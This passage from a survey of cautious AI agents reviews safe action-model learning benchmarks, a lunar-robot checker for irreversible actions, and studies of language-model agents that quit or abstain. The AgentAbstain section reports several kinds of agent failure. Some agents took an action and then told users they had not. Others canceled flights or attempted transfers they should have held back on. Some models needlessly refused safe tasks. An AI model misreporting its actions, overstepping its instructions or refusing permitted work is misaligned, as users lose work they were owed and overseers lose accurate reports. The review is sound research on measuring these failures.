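The theorems assume that the mentor's policy is fixed and that answers are immediate, so they leave out fatigue and delay. These are serious omissions for an agent that asks the mentor on half of its steps. An agent that asks very rarely may have the opposite problem, because a mentor who is seldom needed, like a backup driver who takes over once a month, is likely to be inattentive or out of practice. Recorded demonstrations would help with fatigue and delay, but not with a mentor's inattention or lack of practice.

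*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) argues that a capable mentor can be too costly or impractical at scale, and proposes an agent without one. The agent can act or abstain, and abstains when an input is too unfamiliar. Its average loss shrinks to zero if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can bring the average loss to zero. The design also works only where abstaining is acceptable, so it can't replace the mentor in an operating room.

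The best way to handle delay is to combine a mentor with a known safe region. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car traveling at 30 meters per second needs a maneuver it knows is safe for the next 300 meters, and it has to ask while it still has one. The default then has to be harmless for only ten seconds, a much weaker requirement than being able to wait forever. The surgical robot could meet this requirement by pausing to ask before each cut, while the patient is stable. Once bleeding has started, the robot may not have ten seconds, and it has to choose between clamping and packing using the probabilities it has.

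## What the caution costs in experiments

Even when a cautious agent can safely wait or ask for help, it may need more records than one that guesses, and it may refuse problems it could have solved. Its planning may also be slower, because a cautious model contains extra conditions for the planning program to check. In a test, each of these drawbacks leads to unsolved problems, so a low score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Identifying it matters in practice because more records can fix refusals but may make planning slower.

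### Nearly perfect models that planners could not use

Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM in six benchmark domains: Satellite (pointing satellites), Maintenance (scheduling aircraft mechanics), Miconic (running an elevator), CityCar (managing roads and cars), Briefcase (carrying objects in a briefcase) and Nurikabe (a tile puzzle). They generated 100 problems for each domain and recorded how two standard planning programs solved them with the true model. The planners solved only 52 of the Nurikabe problems. In each of five rounds, Conditional-SAM learned a model from four fifths of these records, and the planners then had 60 seconds to solve each problem in the remaining fifth with that model.

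| Domain | Solved | Ran out of time | Crashed | Truly applicable actions that the model permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Miconic | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CityCar | 25% | 75% | 0% | 99% |
| Briefcase | 16% | 25% | 59% | 100% |
| Nurikabe | 0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

(The paper's text gives 19 percent for Briefcase, but only 16 adds up to 100 with the timeouts and crashes.)

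If a learned model rules out too many actions, a planner eventually reports that a problem has no solution. That never happened in the first five domains. In CityCar and Briefcase, the models allowed almost every valid action, and the planners failed because they ran out of time or memory. The cause of the failures in Nurikabe is less clear, but Mordoch and colleagues suspect the domain's long antecedents, which have up to three literals.

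The way Conditional-SAM builds its models suggests why a nearly perfect model can be so hard to use. The algorithm can rule out a hidden effect only after the records include a case where its antecedent holds. In the elevator domain, a passenger who has reached their floor never gets back on, so no record includes a passenger who is both on board and already served. The algorithm therefore cannot rule out that stopping the elevator would make such a passenger unserved again, so the learned model forbids stopping while anyone is in that condition. This restriction never blocks a real plan, but the planner may have to check it for every passenger at every stop, along with many similar conditions.

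More data made this worse in CityCar. The first trajectory didn't include destroying a road, so the model lacked that action. Once the algorithm learned the action, which has universally quantified effects, the model became much more complex and the planners solved fewer problems.

This drawback may be easier to reduce than refusal. A safe action model predicts exactly what its permitted actions do, so a program could sometimes use the model to prove that a forbidden combination can never arise from a given starting state. The program could then safely drop the condition for that problem.

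### An exploring agent with 100 actions

Jewett and colleagues ran the same six domains in 2026 with much less data, to compare Conditional-SAM with their own exploring agent, OHCAM ("online hypothesis-driven conditional action model learning"). OHCAM has no safety guarantee. It gives each hypothesis about an effect a score,

L = |C| · log α + W · log ε,

where |C| is the number of literals in the antecedent, W is the number of wrong predictions so far, and α and ε are numbers between 0 and 1 that the user picks. Both terms are negative, so a hypothesis loses points for being complicated and for being wrong.

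With α = ε = 0.1 and logarithms to base 10, each literal and each wrong prediction lowers a hypothesis's score by one point. Suppose a robot has wiped 20 plates, and the three it wiped with a dirty sponge stayed dirty. "Wiping always cleans the plate" scores −3 for its three wrong predictions. "Wiping cleans the plate if the sponge is clean" scores higher, at −1 for its one literal. OHCAM adds a literal to an antecedent only if some longer version could still score higher than the best hypotheses it has, which keeps its list short. In Nurikabe, Conditional-SAM had to consider 637,000 hypotheses when it allowed three-literal antecedents, and OHCAM considered fewer than Conditional-SAM did with one-literal antecedents.

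To find actions on which its leading hypotheses disagree, OHCAM simulates sequences of four actions for up to five seconds before each step.

Each algorithm learned from 100 actions per domain. OHCAM chose its own. Conditional-SAM learned from demonstrations by a planner that knew the true model, with 20 percent random actions mixed in for variety. Jewett and colleagues repeated the training five times and tested each learned model on ten harder problems:

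| Domain | Tasks completed with Conditional-SAM | Tasks completed with OHCAM | Applicable actions that Conditional-SAM's model permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| Maintenance | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Briefcase | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Miconic | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| CityCar | 10% | 70% | 99% |
| Nurikabe | 0% | 96% | 100% |

On average, Conditional-SAM completed about 58 percent of the tasks and OHCAM about 94 percent.

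The 36 points between them don't measure how much a safety guarantee lowers the score, because giving up the guarantee is not enough to get a good score. Jewett and colleagues also tested three older methods that have no safety guarantee, and the best averaged about 35 percent.

OHCAM was also free to experiment, unlike a cautious agent. Its experiments produced useful data, since the other algorithms also solved more problems when they learned from OHCAM's records than from records of random actions.

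Conditional-SAM was also handicapped because the experimenters set it to allow for antecedents of three literals in every domain, although only Nurikabe has any that long, so it had far more candidate antecedents to rule out. Part of this handicap comes from caution itself, because a designer who doesn't know the true length has to guess high. On the other hand, Conditional-SAM had expert demonstrations, and the experimenters specified which types of objects the quantified effects involved, whereas OHCAM had to work out those types itself.

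The last column of the table also casts doubt on Jewett and colleagues' explanation in the main text that Conditional-SAM had too little data for its strict safety threshold. In five of the six domains, its models permitted at least 98 percent of the applicable actions in the evaluation data. In their appendix, Jewett and colleagues give a different reason, that planning often timed out because the learned preconditions were so complex. In CityCar, some tasks solvable with OHCAM's simpler preconditions timed out when the experimenters used safe, stricter ones in the same model.

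Briefcase shows the same thing. Jewett and colleagues report an average of 60 percent with the largest spread possible for that average, so Conditional-SAM must have solved every task in three of its five training runs and none in the other two. Yet all five models permitted every applicable action in the evaluation data. In the 2024 tests, Conditional-SAM learned Briefcase from about 6,100 recorded actions and solved only 16 percent of the problems. The two sets of test problems differed, but a shortage of data can hardly explain why the algorithm did worse with 6,100 actions than with 100.

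Satellite is the only domain where the model ruled out many applicable actions. It permitted 80 percent of them, about what one would expect if one of the domain's five actions never appeared in the records. The planner still solved every task, so it evidently didn't need that action.

In CityCar, Conditional-SAM's model predicted none of the changes in the evaluation data, and 0.1 percent of the actions it permitted were not actually applicable. Under the safety theorem that figure should be zero, so the domain or the software probably violated one of the theorem's assumptions.

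OHCAM rarely made a wrong prediction on the evaluation data. In Satellite, it missed about 0.4 percent of the changes that occurred. A safe model guarantees that such surprises won't happen. They barely affect benchmark scores, so the scores don't measure how much that guarantee matters to someone for whom a single surprise would be a disaster.

### Noise and a real robot arm

Noise is a separate problem for Conditional-SAM, because one wrong record can eliminate the true hypothesis, as the misrecorded blood type did in the flu example. Jewett and colleagues randomly corrupted up to 40 percent of the observed facts and raised the budget to 250 actions. As noise increased, OHCAM's completion rate fell gradually, while the other methods' rates dropped sharply. In OHCAM, a wrong prediction only lowers a hypothesis's score, and at 10 percent noise the complexity penalty was enough to prevent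 OHCAM from learning effects that didn't exist.

Another experiment tested OHCAM on a robot arm with a camera. In one task the arm stacked blocks, some of them magnetic, so that lifting one could lift another. In the other it cleaned a plate with sponges that might be wet. After 250 actions with about 5 percent noise, OHCAM solved all 15 test tasks. A model without conditional effects solved 20 percent of the block tasks and 40 percent of the cleaning tasks. Conditional-SAM, learning from OHCAM's records, found no plan for any block task. Even without noise, it could not have learned the block domain safely, because one effect has alternative antecedents, which the algorithm's assumptions exclude.

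When exploring on real hardware, unlike in the simulations, the arm could strain its joints by pressing one block down onto another with a magnetic block between them. A person therefore supervised every experiment, for 45 to 75 minutes of data collection per task. This supervision allowed OHCAM to explore without caution.

### A strict check on irreversible actions only

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* tests a narrower kind of caution. The robot's designers write down each action's preconditions and effects rather than having it learn them, so it is uncertain only about the current state of the base, such as whether a shelf is empty. A language model proposes plans, and a checker called AKR ("asymmetric knowledge-level replanning") determines which steps the robot may take.

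The checker marks each fact as true, false or undecided. Only physical measurements can change these marks, so inventory records and the language model's statements don't count as evidence. An action with undecided preconditions may go ahead only if it is reversible. For an irreversible action, the checker looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle the undecided preconditions, which may mean reading a serial plate for 5.7 seconds or asking Earth for permission and waiting about five minutes.

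The paper proves that no irreversible action starts when one of its preconditions is false, however bad the planner or the records are. The proof assumes that actions change only what the designers listed and that conclusive measurements are correct. An unlisted side effect, like the allergic reaction to the flu drug, would violate the first assumption, so the guarantee doesn't replace learning what effects actions have.

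A second theorem gives the minimum time that any equally strict robot must spend settling undecided preconditions before an irreversible action. In the simulated missions, AKR ordered measurements for this purpose 19 times. In 17 of those cases it took exactly the minimum time, with a single reading of a serial plate.

The experimenters compared AKR with two other rules in a physics simulation of a lunar rover. All three used the same language model and ran nine difficult missions three times each:

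| Rule | When the robot may act on an undecided precondition | Runs completed (of 27) | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKR | only if the action is reversible | 25 | 991 seconds |
| Uniform caution | never | 25 | 1,098 seconds |
| Permissive | always | 24 | 801 seconds |

AKR's median mission took about 24 percent longer than the permissive rule's. Much of the difference comes from one delivery, which took a median of 1,177 seconds under AKR and 412 under the permissive rule. The robot had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read the serial plate, and it can read plates only with an empty gripper. It had to put the item back, read the plate and pick the item up again. This took about eight minutes, of which the reading took 5.7 seconds. A planner that accounted for the check in advance could have avoided most of that delay. Measured against the fastest successful run on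 the same mission, the median run took 1.10 times as long under AKR, 1.13 times under the permissive rule and 1.50 times under uniform caution.

These times leave out the language model's thinking time, because the simulation stopped the clock during each call. Including it would have added a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR, 1,080 under uniform caution and 681 under the permissive rule.

AKR took longer, but it greatly reduced the danger. In 21,000 simplified simulations with correct measurements, it never took an irreversible action on a false precondition, while the permissive rule did so in about 7 percent of trials. In 58 runs of the full rover simulation, the language model proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions during normal work, and the experimenters inserted four more. AKR blocked all 23. The permissive rule allowed all 21 such actions that came up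 in its 36 runs, and eight had hazardous results. In six of those eight, the robot tried to put cargo on an occupied stand and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot can't pick it up. AKR completed 5 of 7 runs of that delivery and the permissive rule 2 of 9, including runs with inserted proposals, so caution also made the robot more useful here.

Uniform caution could bring the robot to a standstill. Suppose it doesn't know whether its gripper is holding something. It can read a serial plate only with an empty gripper, and it can empty the gripper only onto a shelf that it knows is free. If it doesn't know of a free shelf, it can't do anything to learn more. In the simplified simulations with correct measurements, 319 trials under uniform caution reached the limit on planning calls with the state of the gripper or its contents still unresolved. An exhaustive search of 30 such states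 found no permitted plan in 29 of them. AKR gets out of this situation by trying to put the item down.

AKR's advantage over conventional space software is even larger. On seven missions with unforeseen faults or obstacles, AKR completed 20 of 21 runs, while two systems that follow procedures written in advance completed none and stopped to wait for new instructions. On routine deliveries, though, AKR was slower, with a median time of 1,201 seconds against 464 and 471 for the other two systems. It therefore seems sensible to use a fixed procedure where one exists and AKR where none does.

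The guarantee also holds up reasonably well when some measurements are wrong. In the full simulation, 0.7 percent of sensor readings were false. In the simplified simulation, AKR took no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2 percent. At 5 percent, it took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials.

### Language models that may quit

Most language-model agents have no such checker, so their caution depends on the model and its instructions. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested how changing the instructions affected 12 language models on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Each task was harmless in intent but left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

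Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions: ordinary ones, ones that mentioned it could quit, and ones that ordered it to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences for any of its next actions. The order comes close to the rule of acting only when certain, except that the agent could still take any action that was definitely safe. Another language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The order raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by only 0.17.

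| Model | Tasks it quit under the strict order | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

A model quit 72 percent of its tasks and still scored as equally helpful, but the scoring explains much of this result. A helpfulness score of 1 means "some small chance" that the agent did what the user wanted, and the 12 models averaged exactly 1.0 when their instructions didn't mention quitting, so their scores had little room to fall. The scoring instructions also tell an agent that can't finish to explain why, so a good explanation could earn credit. And since every task was a trap of some kind, the experiment couldn't show how often the strict order would make an agent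 quit an ordinary task unnecessarily.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both needless caution and wrongly going ahead with a task. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always refuses or always acts gets 0.

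The 17 models tested, all available by May 2026, handled both versions correctly 45.7 percent of the time on average. They acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the safe versions and held back on 59.1 percent of the others. If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, the expected score would be roughly 48 percent, so the models showed little sign of reliably telling the two versions apart. The two best models reached nearly the same score in opposite ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5 percent) acted correctly on 90.5 percent of the safe versions but held back on only 65.4 percent of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4 percent) held back on 79.0 percent of the others but failed 23.5 percent of the safe versions.

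Some failures were worse than just going ahead. In 2.6 percent of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user that they had not. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer five million dollars and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

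Giving an agent a way to stop doesn't guarantee that it will make fewer serious errors. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tests a controller that helps tool-using models decide when to act and when to stop. On 89 kinds of task that were new to the controller, it raised the average scores of three models slightly, by 0.02 to 0.06. For two of the three, the gain could be due to chance. Critical errors became more common in every evaluation for which the paper reports them in detail.

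Models also sometimes ask for help when doing so is bound to lower their score, as *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found. Models could consult an expert of known accuracy for a stated deduction in points. When the deduction for waiting is 1.5 points, even a perfect expert leaves the model with at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points for the question.

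The lunar checker is cautious only about actions that nobody can undo. By contrast, when the language models that Liu and colleagues tested should have held back, they refused at almost the same rate whether the task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (63 percent), or only asked for information (62 percent).
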